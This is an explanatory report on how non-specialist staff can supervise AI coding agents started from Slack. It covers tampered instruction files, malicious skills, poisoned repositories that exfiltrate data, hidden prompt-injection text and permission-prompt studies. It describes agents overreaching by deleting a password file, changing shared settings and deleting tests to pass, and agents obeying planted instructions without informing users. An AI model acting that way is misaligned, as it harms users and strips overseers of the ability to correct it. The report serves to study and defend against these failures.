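# How non-specialist staff can oversee the AI coding agents they start

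## Who starts coding-agent tasks and what they can see

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits a piece of software's code, runs commands and returns finished changes. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes it as a language model working in a loop with outside tools. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and feeds the result back, and the loop runs until the task counts as complete. Older coding assistants suggested the next line or block as a programmer typed, whereas an agent takes on a whole job, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the person who asked for it can do something else in the meantime.

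Coding agents accept requests in ordinary language, so the person making the request need not be a programmer. Several companies have put their agents into Slack, a workplace chat service, where one message can start a task. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes an agent that anyone in a channel can use, including on company code if an administrator has connected that code. The person who launches the task, the starter, may be the only human watching until a finished change appears. How well they can watch depends a good deal on what the tool shows them.

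### One task from message to release

Suppose a support manager at an online shop keeps hearing from customers whose refunds have not arrived. In its refund email, the shop promises the money within three days, but banks take up to ten. The manager asks the coding agent in the support channel to correct the email.

Whether that message starts a task depends on the product. The code sits in a repository, the shared store of a project's code and its history, and a support manager usually has no account there. According to Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag*, the agent works under its own accounts, which an administrator sets up for each channel, so a member with no access to a repository can still ask the agent to read it. Anthropic says that by default the manager does not even need a Claude account, though an administrator can restrict who may use the agent. GitHub, which hosts repositories,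 has a stricter rule for its agent, Copilot. Under GitHub's *Integrating Copilot cloud agent with Slack*, only people with write access, meaning permission to add changes to a repository, can start or steer a task that changes code. The manager could not start the task but could still influence it, because Copilot takes in the whole conversation.

If the shop uses Claude Tag, a working indicator appears at the bottom of the Slack thread. According to Anthropic, the system builds a sandbox (a temporary, isolated computer in the cloud) and the agent copies the repository into it. The manager doesn't see this, but does get a checklist with items such as "find the refund email" and "update the wording". The agent ticks these off by editing its first reply. Slack doesn't send notifications for edits, so the thread can look frozen while the agent is working.

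An engineer watching the same thread would want to know which repository the agent had copied. OpenAI's agent, Codex, provides similar information. According to OpenAI's *Use Codex in Slack*, it replies with the name of the environment it has chosen, which is the one the person used most recently if the request is ambiguous. An engineer could tell from a name like "storefront-legacy" that the agent was in the wrong place, but the manager would have to ask someone.

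Now the agent looks for the sentence to change. In this shop, the email takes the number three from a setting that a second program also uses to decide when to warn the finance team about a late refund. The agent could write "ten" into the email or change the setting from 3 to 10. Either way, the manager gets the email they asked for and the checklist has one ticked item, but changing the setting also delays the finance warning by a week. An engineer who saw the changed setting would search for everything else that relied on it.

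The agent then runs the tests, small programs that check whether the code still behaves as expected. One test fails because it compares the email with the old sentence, so the agent has to update the test, which is routine. Deleting the test would also remove the failure, and the manager could read "all tests pass" in either case.

Code work in Claude Tag usually ends with a draft pull request and a link to it in the thread. A pull request is a proposed change that waits for review before it joins the main code. The most important part for a reviewer is the diff, the line-by-line record of what the change adds and removes. The manager gets the link, but it may well lead to an error page if the repository is private.

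The clearest description of what appears where is in the documentation for an older product, Anthropic's *Claude Code in Slack*, which runs each task under the starter's own account. Slack shows status updates, a closing summary and buttons. The full transcript, code changes and file operations are on a separate web page. GitHub (2026) has since moved more of this into the chat, with a dedicated channel for each task where the team can follow the plan, inspect the diffs and preview the output. A preview of the refund email would help the manager a lot. The diff would show them a removed line with a 3 in it and an added line with a 10, which is exactly what they expected.

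An engineer then reads the diff, may ask for a correction, and merges the pull request, accepting it into the main code. In many companies the main code is a protected branch, which people can change only under set rules, such as approval from a second person. After the merge, the company releases the new version, often automatically, and the next customer who gets a refund receives the new email.

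The manager knows refunds well and would notice at once that the email now promises ten days where the banks' terms say ten *business* days. The engineer has never answered a refund complaint and could easily have approved that mistake. But the manager can only judge the emails they look at. The version for partial refunds might be wrong, and the manager never receives the finance warning.

Anthropic advises people using Claude Tag to read work more carefully when the stakes are higher, and to read closely anything that goes to a customer or changes a system. The refund email does both. The manager can follow that advice for the email's wording, but reading the setting and the test more carefully doesn't help them.

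### What makes someone a non-specialist

The manager might have three kinds of knowledge that are easily confused. The first is knowledge of the business task, such as what the refund policy is, what customers complain about, and which promises the shop can keep. The second is knowing how to use agents, a skill that can be taught. Anthropic's *Good habits for working with Claude Tag* tells people to name the outcome they want, say what counts as done, and ask for proof such as test output or the diff. The third is knowing code well enough to read a diff and predict what it will do.

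A manager who has run agents every day for a year may word requests better than most engineers and still not know what a changed line does. Asking for the diff as proof is a sound habit, but somebody has to be able to read it. *Anyone can now bring their ideas into the company* (McLachlan, 2026) describes a designer who has noticed wrong spacing for months and a support lead who knows which setting confuses customers every week. McLachlan writes that when such people try to make the change themselves, they cannot show engineering that it works. The post is marketing for Replit, which sells a coding agent, but the problem it describes is real enough. These people know exactly what should change but cannot tell whether the code does it.

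A non-specialist is someone who cannot judge code by reading it, however much they know about the business or about agents. Judging code means being able to read the diff, say what the change will do when it runs, and identify anything in it that the task did not call for.

A designer who can read page markup (the tags that arrange text and images on a web page) is harder to classify than the support manager. If the refund change touches only the layout and text of the email, the designer can judge it about as well as anyone. If the diff also contains the refund setting and a rewritten test, the designer is a non-specialist for those lines. They still have an advantage over the manager because they can notice the extra lines and ask why a change of wording needed them.

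An engineer with ten years of Python experience may receive a diff in Rust, a programming language they have never used. They will miss faults specific to Rust, but they will probably still recognise a deleted test, a new connection to an outside server or a password in the wrong file, since these look much the same in most languages. They still count as a specialist, but should pass questions about Rust itself to a colleague who knows it.

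The definition applies to a person in relation to a particular change. A designer can be qualified to judge one change but not the next, so a company can't easily write its rules as a list of job titles.

### How common such starters are

Most of the available numbers come from OpenAI and concern Codex. OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2 June 2026) reports that knowledge workers make up about 20 percent of Codex's more than 5 million weekly users, or roughly a million people, and are adopting it more than three times as fast as developers. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reported that the number of non-developer users in organisations had grown 189-fold since August 2025. The increase was 137-fold among people with individual accounts and 12-fold inside OpenAI.

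The 189-fold growth mostly reflects a small starting number. Codex was still a programmers' tool in August 2025, and OpenAI published the growth without the underlying head count. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), the source of the growth figures, also found that only 17.3 percent of organisational users had used Codex in the previous 28 days.

The bigger problem is how the study defines a non-developer. Johnston and colleagues used an automated classifier to label each request, then grouped users by their most common label over the past 30 days rather than by job title. They pooled office work and personal use as "non-developer". In a small sample of employees, the labels matched job titles well, with over 90 percent of engineers classed as developers and over 90 percent of sales staff as knowledge workers. Even so, a support manager who mostly asks Codex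 to change code would count as a developer. The 189-fold figure therefore excludes the non-specialists who change the most code and includes many people who change none.

Knowledge workers' use of Codex suggests the same. Each week, 72 percent of them produce documents, images, spreadsheets and similar files. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) lists reports, presentations and contracts among their main products. In a given week, 46 percent write code and 47 percent do what OpenAI calls engineering operations. But OpenAI's examples are a researcher's script for cleaning a dataset and an executive's tool for turning files into a weekly report. Such work can be done without touching a repository that anyone else depends on. The people who would send the refund-email request are an unknown fraction of the 20 percent, plus an unknown number whom OpenAI counts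 as developers.

Linear, which makes software for planning and tracking development work, has published something closer to a direct count. Linear's *AI usage patterns in software teams* (2026) gives the share of users in each function who attached a pull request in the previous 30 days:

| Function | June 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 20% | 22% | 34% |
| Founders | 11% | 12% | 23% |
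| Product | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| Design | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| Go-to-market | 1% | 1% | 3% |

Nearly all of the rise outside engineering came in the second year. Agents are the obvious explanation, but the data do not prove it, since Linear does not report whether an agent wrote any of these changes. Over the two years, teams that had connected a coding agent went from 21 pull requests a week to 65, while other teams went from 8 to 10, but the first group was already busier. The table counts the people who opened pull requests, whether or not anyone merged them (the software company epilot has published a count of merged ones). It also misses every repository that a customer has not connected to Linear, which is why Linear calls the numbers floors. Still, the share of product people attaching a pull request in a month rose from one in thirty to about one in ten, which is a real change and better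 evidence about shared code than anything in the Codex figures.

Public records are little help in counting how many agent pull requests begin with someone like the support manager. Agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026, according to GitHub figures cited in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). But *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) explains that an agent may submit a pull request under the name of the person who triggered it or under its own account. Claude Tag uses its own account, so the support manager's name need not appear as the author. Their employer could still find it, because Claude Tag administrators can see a log of what the agent did and who requested each task. Each company could get its own count within an afternoon by matching those names to job titles, which outsiders cannot do.

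### Tampered instructions and anomalous actions

Two different things can go wrong in the refund task that the manager would have to notice, and they call for different evidence.

The first is a tampered instruction, meaning text that steers the agent and that someone without authority over the task has added or altered. The manager's message is only part of the text that steers the agent. The agent also reads other messages in the thread and notes saved for the channel. The repository may contain an instruction file, which the agent treats as standing orders, and an administrator may have attached skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts. In Claude Tag, anyone in the channel can add to its notes and anyone with write access can edit the instruction file, but only an owner of the organisation's account can add a skill. An unfamiliar instruction has not necessarily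 been tampered with. For example, a colleague who replies in the manager's thread with an extra request is using Claude Tag as Anthropic intended.

An anomalous action is anything the agent does that does not fit the task, whatever the cause. Often it is overreach, meaning the agent does more than the starter asked for. For example, it might change the refund setting when the request was about the wording of an email.

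Either can happen without the other. Suppose somebody slips a line into the instruction file saying that every customer email must send a hidden copy to an outside address. The agent opens the email's code, edits it, runs the tests and opens a pull request, which are the same steps it would take for the job the manager requested. With the refund setting, nobody has tampered with anything, and the agent has picked a bad way of doing what it was told. To catch the planted line, the manager would need to see the instruction file and know who is allowed to edit it. Catching the altered setting would require seeing what the agent did to the code and knowing what a change of wording normally involves. The thread may give the manager the same ticked checklist, short summary and link in both cases.

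## Tampered instructions and which of them a starter could notice

### Tampering and ordinary mistakes

Whether an instruction counts as tampered depends on who put it there, however ordinary it looks. Suppose the refund email promises the money within five days because the agent read the words "say five days" somewhere and followed them. The customer gets the same email whether the words were a mistake or tampering. If the manager typed them by accident, they were a mistake, which the manager can find by rereading the request. If somebody with no say over refund emails slipped them into a file that the agent reads, they were tampering.

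An agent can also misread a good request. Asked to correct "the refund email", it might rewrite the one for partial refunds, and the manager would only need to explain again. Or the manager might paste in a complaint from a customer who demands the money today, and the agent might treat the demand as part of its task. The customer has no authority over the shop's code but wasn't trying to steer the agent, so this is closer to a misreading than to tampering.

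A bad but authorised rule is harder to tell from a planted one, because both can sit in the same instruction file. Someone on the team wrote the authorised rule, but the code has since changed. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another, then had Claude Code and Codex add a feature to each. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1 percent of their choices. Claude Code reported the disagreement at the end of 79 of its 80 runs but followed the file anyway. One of its replies described the existing code as going against the file, which would probably lead a non-specialist to conclude that the code needed fixing. Codex rarely mentioned the conflict. In 20 of its 80 runs, it changed working code to match the file, which broke the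 project's own tests in 17 cases.

The manager could not tell such a rule from a planted one by reading the chat thread. Telling them apart takes the file's history and somebody who knows which rules the team agreed on.

### Why an agent can take text as an order

A language model receives its task as one long text, which includes the starter's message, the contents of files and the results of commands the agent has run. The surrounding software labels the parts, and model makers train their models to give some labels more weight than others. Xu and Wu describe a ranking that places messages from the agent's maker and its user above tool output, which is what the agent gets back when it opens a file or a web page. The ranking is a defence against prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions in material an agent reads to make the agent obey them.

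Instruction files rank near the top of that ranking. Claude Code inserts the project's file into a user message, with a preamble instructing the model to follow it exactly. The preamble doesn't identify who last edited the file, so a planted line has the same authority as the team's own rules. When Xu and Wu added a single sentence to the user's own instruction file, giving existing code precedence over documentation, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 percent. Their sentence was helpful, and they did not test a hostile one, but there is no obvious reason why it would have less effect.

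Lower-ranked text can still steer the agent. Xu and Wu point out that an agent with no instruction on some point may follow tool output, such as an error message that recommends a fix. The starter often wants this. "Fix the problem in this ticket" is a request to read somebody else's text and act on it, so an agent that ignored everything other people wrote would be of little use.

### What someone could check in the refund task

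| Source of instruction | The manager could check | An engineer would need to check | No person would normally see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's message | Everything they typed | Technical terms they may have misused | Invisible characters in pasted text |
| Thread replies, tickets and comments | Who wrote each one, and whether it fits the refund policy | Requests about code or settings | Text hidden from the displayed page |
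| Channel notes | The rules that the agent lists when asked | Rules about code or tools | Rules that the agent leaves out of its answer |
| Instruction file | Rules about customers, if someone shows them the file | Rules about code, and who changed them | Invisible characters in the file |
| Skills | The name and description | The full instructions and any scripts | Which lines changed what the agent did |
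| Material met during the task | Almost nothing | Files, tests and error messages in the session record | Text that left no record |

The manager has the best chance of noticing tampered instructions when they appear in the thread itself. A reply asking the agent to send refund confirmations to an extra address "for the audit" might look harmless to an engineer, but the manager would know that there is no audit. Anthropic warns users of its older Slack product that Claude may follow directions from other messages in the conversation, and advises using it only in conversations they trust. According to Anthropic, when someone mentions Claude Tag partway through a thread, it reads the opening message, the earlier replies and every reply after that, and it can also search the workspace's public channels by keyword while it works. The manager can scroll back through the thread, but would have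 to ask which messages it read elsewhere.

A ticket on a web page can contain text that the page doesn't display, such as a note marked as a comment or characters with no width. The manager could read the ticket twice and miss this text, and so could an engineer who never opened the raw version. OWASP, a foundation that publishes software security guidance, also lists project documentation, error output, release notes and fetched web pages in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* as places where an attacker can leave instructions for a coding agent.

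Instruction files are different because people write them in ordinary language. Someone who can't read a diff could still understand the planted line about hidden copies of customer emails. Anthropic explains that in Claude Tag, the repository's instruction file and skills take effect once the agent has copied the repository. The manager has no account there, so they never see the file. Even if they did, they might not notice anything wrong with a planted line that named a different mail library.

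Anyone in the channel can check its saved notes in seconds by asking the agent "what do you remember about this channel?", as Anthropic suggests.

### Skills that loosen oversight and skills that attack

People write skills to be reused, so a single line can reach thousands of agents. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) examined 1.53 million English-language skills from public GitHub repositories for lines that change how much control a person has. A loosening line tells the agent to act without asking, skip a check, or carry on where it would otherwise stop. A tightening line adds control, for example by requiring approval before a release. Sanko and Tian searched for likely phrases, labelled 2,097 passages by hand (with a language model as a second coder for some), and trained a classifier to label the rest.

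They found at least one loosening line in 5.8 percent of skills and at least one tightening line in 16.9 percent. In the hand-labelled sample, 70.1 percent of loosening lines applied unconditionally, rather than only in certain situations such as automated test runs. Skills that ran shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) or installed other software had about 1.8 times the odds of containing a loosening line as other skills with similar amounts of oversight language.

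Most of these lines are not tampering. People wrote them so that a job could run without interruptions, and in most cases they probably had good reason. But the manager has little chance of noticing when the agent skips a question it would otherwise have asked. Some lines also remove the messages the manager depends on. Among the most widely copied loosening lines, the most common kind told the agent to act without informing the user.

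The 5.8 percent figure is more likely too low than too high. The classifier found only 61 percent of the loosening lines in its test set, and the phrase search had already missed many others. Sanko and Tian counted what skills contain without running any agents, so their figures don't show how often agents follow such lines.

In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how two agents, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, respond to malicious skills. They took 471 harmful commands from a public library of security tests and had six language models write innocent-sounding descriptions for them, producing 2,826 malicious skills. They then had the agents build a small web application in a repository containing one of these skills. Over 5,629 completed runs, Gemini complied with the skill in 95.5 to 96.1 percent of its runs and Qwen in 71.6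 to 74.0 percent, depending on the scoring rule. The agents explicitly recognised a threat in 1.99 percent of all runs.

A run counted as "went along" if the agent said that it would run the harmful command or that it had done so. The researchers could confirm actual execution in only one run, which they attribute to their 120-second limit and a restrictive sandbox. The set-up also favoured the attack, because the request told the two agents to look at the available skills and carry out the necessary steps without stopping to ask, and every action was approved automatically. All the skills used the same style of disguise, so another style could give a higher or lower figure.

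How often the agent recognises tampering matters more for someone like the support manager, who would rely on the agent to warn them. Gemini tended to write that it would run the command because the project's guidelines required it, and a well-behaved agent would write much the same about a genuine set-up step.

### Whether the starter's wording changes the risk

If agents rarely recognise tampering, a starter might be able to make them more careful by changing how they ask. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a benchmark called CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos). It uses 20 real open-source repositories with planted code that would send data to an outside server if it ran. Codex, using the model GPT-5.4, had to install the project, run its tests, fix a bug or add a feature.

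Each request came in four wordings, one plain, one chatty and vague, one terse, and one hurried and full of typing errors. The last three were modelled on prompts that people had posted on social media. The agent worked with no added rules, with ordinary skills, or with ordinary skills plus security rules. Two ways of planting the code brought the total to 1,920 cases, of which 1,917 gave a usable result. An attack counted as successful only if the data reached the simulated outside server, which is a stricter test than a statement of intent.

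| Condition | Attack succeeded | Agent warned | Task done, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the project | 24.9% | 34.9% | 50.0% |
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% | 34.9% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% | 44.7% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% | 36.7% |
| Plain wording | 25.8% | 12.7% | 42.5% |
| Chatty and vague | 21.1% | 11.9% | 41.5% |
| Terse | 20.5% | 10.6% | 40.5% |
| Hurried, with typing errors | 26.5% | 11.9% | 41.8% |
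| No added rules | 22.6% | 10.5% | 46.3% |
| Ordinary skills | 25.5% | 10.1% | 37.1% |
| Skills plus security rules | 22.3% | 14.8% | 41.2% |

The wording of a request changes the risk a little. After adjusting for the task and the rules, terse requests had about 29 percent lower odds of a successful attack than plain ones (odds ratio 0.71, 95 percent interval 0.51 to 0.98). That result only just reaches the usual threshold for significance, and the other two wordings did not differ reliably from the plain one. Zhu and colleagues chose these three styles from fifteen because they stood out most in a trial on part of the same benchmark, so most other ways of phrasing a request probably matter even less.

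Terse requests didn't make the agent more careful. In one matched pair, the agent given the plain request ran 52 commands, including six test runs, and set off the planted code. Given the terse request, it ran 37 commands, including two test runs, and never reached the code. Zhu and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the paper that a short request makes the agent explore more thoroughly, which is hard to reconcile with those counts. The agent also finished fewer tasks when requests were terse. The share of tasks finished without an attack therefore hardly changed, so the manager can't make the shop safer by writing shorter messages.

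The choice of task made a far bigger difference. The agent tended to inspect the set-up files when asked to install a project, and it sometimes noticed the planted code. When asked to run the tests, it treated the test files as things to run. In every task except installation, the planted code was in the tests. Asking an agent for test output as proof is still sensible, but it carries a risk that a starter would be unlikely to guess.

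Security rules produced more warnings without clearly reducing successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run, so a starter who gets a warning can't assume that the agent stopped in time. The lack of a warning is not reassuring either, because the refund request resembles the bug and feature tasks, where the agent warned in fewer than 2 percent of cases and the attack succeeded several times as often.

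All these percentages apply to repositories that someone has already poisoned, so they don't measure how often that happens. They also vary by product. With no added rules, 12.2 percent of the attacks in the test-running task succeeded against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, compared with 44.7 percent against Codex running GPT-5.4. A newer model, GPT-5.5, did no better overall in Codex than GPT-5.4. CIPR planted code rather than written instructions, so it is better evidence about material an agent encounters during a task than about instruction files. Nobody was watching the agents in CIPR or in the malicious-skill tests, so neither experiment can show whether a starter would have noticed anything.

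### Showing where instructions came from

Filtering hidden text requires no work from the starter. GitHub removes hidden characters from what users type before passing it to Copilot, and also withholds ticket text that someone has hidden from the page by marking it as a comment. The filter does not remove visible instructions. GitHub describes it for tickets and comments but does not mention files that the agent opens later, so OWASP's advice to scan code and commits for invisible characters is also worth following. GitHub also prevents the agent from seeing comments by people without write access, which would stop a stranger's visible text too, but this rule does not cover Slack messages.

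A display of everything the agent was given would help the manager more, since so much of it is in plain language. Existing products offer parts of this. Claude Tag lists its channel notes on request, and GitHub links to the session record in the message attached to each of Copilot's changes. But a list written by the agent is weak evidence, because the agent can also be instructed to leave things out. The list should come from the software that assembles the agent's input. Even if the list is complete, a manager faced with three hundred lines about build commands will stop reading long before the planted one. Showing only what has changed since the last task would make the list more manageable.

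Each instruction could also appear with its author's name and the date it was last changed. Repositories already keep this history for instruction files, so it is easy to show, and a note such as "added yesterday by someone in another department" gives the manager a reason to ask about the change. The name can mislead, though, because the attacker Zhu and colleagues describe may have taken over a real contributor's account, and a tampered instruction would then appear under a familiar name. When an agent wrote the instruction, the useful name is that of the person who asked for it, whom GitHub records as co-author of Copilot's changes.

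The history also needs protection. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that records where each installed instruction came from and keeps a log in which later alterations show up. By default, the stamp on its installation record reveals accidental changes, but an attacker working under the same user account could forge a valid stamp.

Requiring an engineer to approve edits to instruction files may be the strongest of these measures, but how much it achieves depends on whether the engineer reads the file. OWASP recommends such approval, with named reviewers, including for edits the agent makes to its own rules. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files in fairly popular public repositories. In 71.9 percent of them, nobody made a substantive comment on the instructions.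 The pull request also contained other changes in 69 percent of cases, and in a third of all the pull requests reviewers commented on something else but not on the instructions. A company may be stricter than a public project, and some reviewers may have read the file carefully and found nothing to add. Still, requiring a separate pull request for every change to an instruction file would make those changes harder to miss.

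Having another AI system do this review would not solve the problem. Yang, He and Zhou gave the full repository to three AI reviewers, which raised between 1.3 and 3.9 percent of the concerns that human reviewers had raised. No AI reviewer caught more than one of the 38 human concerns about security. In several cases the AI reviewer loaded the file under review as its own instructions and obeyed the rules it was supposed to be checking. Requiring approval for edits also does not cover lines added before the requirement began, or Claude Tag's channel notes, which any member can change without an engineer.

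An approved list of skills has a similar gap. Claude Tag restricts who can add a skill directly, but skills stored in a repository load along with it, and anyone with write access there can change them, so the list has to cover both kinds. Yang, Fu and colleagues recommend treating outside skills like unverified programs and reviewing their security before any agent loads them. Listing a skill by name is not enough, because its contents can change after approval. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* describes a system that stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the skill's text, and stops the installation if the text no longer matches.

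A fingerprint shows that a skill hasn't changed since someone approved it, but the approver may have missed something. Sanko and Tian found no link between a repository's popularity and fewer loosening lines, so popularity is a poor guide. Neither of the two skill scanners they tested caught more than 46 percent of such lines, and both often flagged lines that tightened oversight. Reading by hand is more feasible than it sounds, since 960 wordings accounted for half of all the loosening lines in circulation. The support manager could usefully do some of that reading, because they know more than most engineers about business questions such as whether an agent may change a customer email without asking anyone.

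## Recognising anomalous actions while the agent works

If nobody notices a tampered instruction in the text an agent reads, the person who started the agent can still catch it when the agent acts on it. For instance, the planted line about hidden copies of customer emails does no damage until the agent changes the email's code. The person might also catch actions that involve no tampering, such as the agent changing the refund setting on its own initiative. In either case, they have to see the action and know that it doesn't belong.

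### What makes an action anomalous

An action is anomalous if it has an effect that the person who started the agent didn't ask for and doesn't need in order to get what they asked for. Whether an action is anomalous therefore depends on the request. Deleting files is normal in a clean-up, for example, but anomalous when the task is to change an email's wording.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, use a stricter version that software can check. An action counts as "overeager" if the request didn't authorise it, explicitly or by implication, and it either changes something or reads from a place listed in advance as sensitive. Reading an ordinary file doesn't count, and neither does an intention the agent never carries out. In their main example, someone casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth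 looks like an old leftover but holds the only copy of the passwords for the live system. Three of the four agents they tried deleted the password file.

The "by implication" part of that definition is hard to apply because people rarely list what is off limits. Qu and colleagues ran some scenarios with and without an explicit statement of what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code's rate of overreach was zero with the statement and 17.1 percent without it, and other combinations of agent and model showed a similar rise. The style of a request made little difference in the poisoned-repository experiment, but a sentence such as "change only the wording of the refund email" may well be worth typing. It also gives the manager something definite to compare the agent's actions with.

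Overreach is different from error and from harm. Writing "ten days" instead of "ten business days" is an error in the requested work, while changing the refund setting is overreach. Harm is the damage that results, such as the delayed finance warning, and many cases of error and overreach cause none. An agent can also overreach without breaking any access rule. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners. One had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others as well.

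If the agent is editing the refund email and corrects a misspelt greeting that nobody mentioned, the correction is anomalous, even though the manager would probably be grateful for it. "Anomalous" means only that somebody should look at the action, not that it is wrong. Here somebody should look because the greeting might be in a template that twenty other emails use. Updating the outdated test is not anomalous, because the requested change cannot pass without it, but deleting the test would be.

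Now suppose the manager asks the agent to delete all refund records older than a year, not knowing that the accountants need them, and the agent does so. Comparing the agent's actions with the request won't flag the deletion, so somebody has to judge harm separately. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a review of real sessions in which a model graded how severe any harm was on one scale and how explicitly the user had asked for the action on another. The manager needs a colleague who knows about record-keeping, and a better view of the agent's work wouldn't help.

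A familiar command can be even harder to recognise as anomalous. In many web projects, typing "npm run analyze" runs whatever script a project file lists under the name "analyze". If the agent has edited that file, the same command may now send data to an outside server. The definition refers to effects because a command can seem to fit the task even when its effect does not.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a task that involves no code. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file would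 refuse.

The most severe failures may also be the hardest to notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) showed 73 experienced users short descriptions of ways an agent can fail the person who delegated the work, and participants rated the more severe failures as harder to notice. These were opinions about written scenarios, not measurements of what people actually notice. Counting complaints would not settle the matter either. Only 5 of the 17 people who rated "bypassing a security control" said they had experienced it, and it is hard to know how many others had experienced it without finding out.

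### How people outside software judged an agent's actions

The usual way to involve a person while an agent works is a permission prompt, which asks them to allow or deny an action before it runs. Most research on these prompts uses programmers as participants. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest test of people like the support manager. It analysed data from 113 adults in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry.

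Participants supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and evening planning. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass nobody had mentioned. Every prompt described the action in plain language and gave the amount, recipient or data involved.

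Yan compared three arrangements. One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. For a second group of 44, a model reviewed the actions in advance, let 8 through and passed 10 to the person. The remaining 35 first set a standing rule ("do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Other actions, such as adding a trip to a calendar, ran without a prompt.

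Requiring approval for every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach, automated review blocked 53.9 percent, and people's own rules blocked about 40 percent (97 of 245 attempts). Required actions mostly went through in all three groups, so the differences don't come from one group refusing everything. The difference between the rules and approving every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between the rules and automated review did not.

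The 53.9 percent reflects people's decisions, not the reviewing model's. The model sent all 7 overreach actions to the person, along with 3 required ones. Even with this shorter list, people approved nearly half of the overreach actions.

The table gives the share of people who approved each overreach action when they saw a prompt. In the rules group, only people whose rule was "ask" saw one.

| Overreach action | Approved every action | Automated review first | Own rules |
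|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |

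The airport call is the unrequested but useful action mentioned earlier. Most people were happy to have it, so approving it was hardly a failure of oversight. Excluding the call, the group that had to approve every action blocked about two thirds of the overreach. It is harder to excuse the approvals from the third of people who let the assistant read their private messages.

The rules did worst because most of them only postponed the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, or 81 percent, and "never" for only 16. When the later prompts appeared, people approved two thirds of the overreach. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's approval and only 15 ran automatically.

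It is less clear why this group said yes so often, and Yan had no data on people's reasons. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since these people saw 10.9 prompts on average, against 18 in the group that approved everything. Strict people may have chosen "never" and stopped getting prompts, leaving more permissive people to answer the later ones. But that can't fully explain the result, because the group let through 60 percent of all overreach even with the automatic blocks counted. Perhaps people who have just chosen "ask me first" take the arrival of a prompt as a sign that the protection is working.

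The rules also didn't keep people consistent with their earlier answers. Before the simulated day, everyone answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, a person in the rules group had answered "never" to an action that an "ask" rule later put in front of them, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. Reading private information was the easiest category to settle in advance, because a "never" rule would not have blocked any required action. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", which was understandable because they didn't know what the day's tasks would require.

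The participants are the right kind of people for a comparison with the refund email, but the tasks are too different. Anyone can judge a lounge pass, and nothing in the simulation looked like code. No real money or messages were at stake, so people may have been more relaxed than they would be at work. The descriptions were also accurate, because the researcher had fixed them in advance, and 7 of the 18 actions were overreach, a far higher share than would normally occur in a working day. With clear, accurate descriptions and frequent overreach, people outside software stopped a little over half of it at best. Participants in all three groups nevertheless reported feeling in control.

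### How technical users judged commands

Coding agents usually ask for permission to run commands, which are harder to read than a request like "buy a $25 airport lounge pass". In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked through coding sessions in a specially built test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

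The testers blocked the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053 (13.6 percent). Anthropic's action classifier, a model that allows or blocks each agent action before it runs, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers blocked something the classifier allowed only six times. Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for those who had answered 50 or more prompts.

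Anthropic sells this product and published the experiment to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked on somebody else's code in an artificial setting, where nothing they cared about could break. Developers might be more careful with their own projects, or more hurried. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17 to 5 percent compares different people, and Anthropic does not report how it chose when each tester would see the command. Still, 13.6 percent is so low that approval by a person would look like a strong safeguard only if these problems had greatly reduced the figure.

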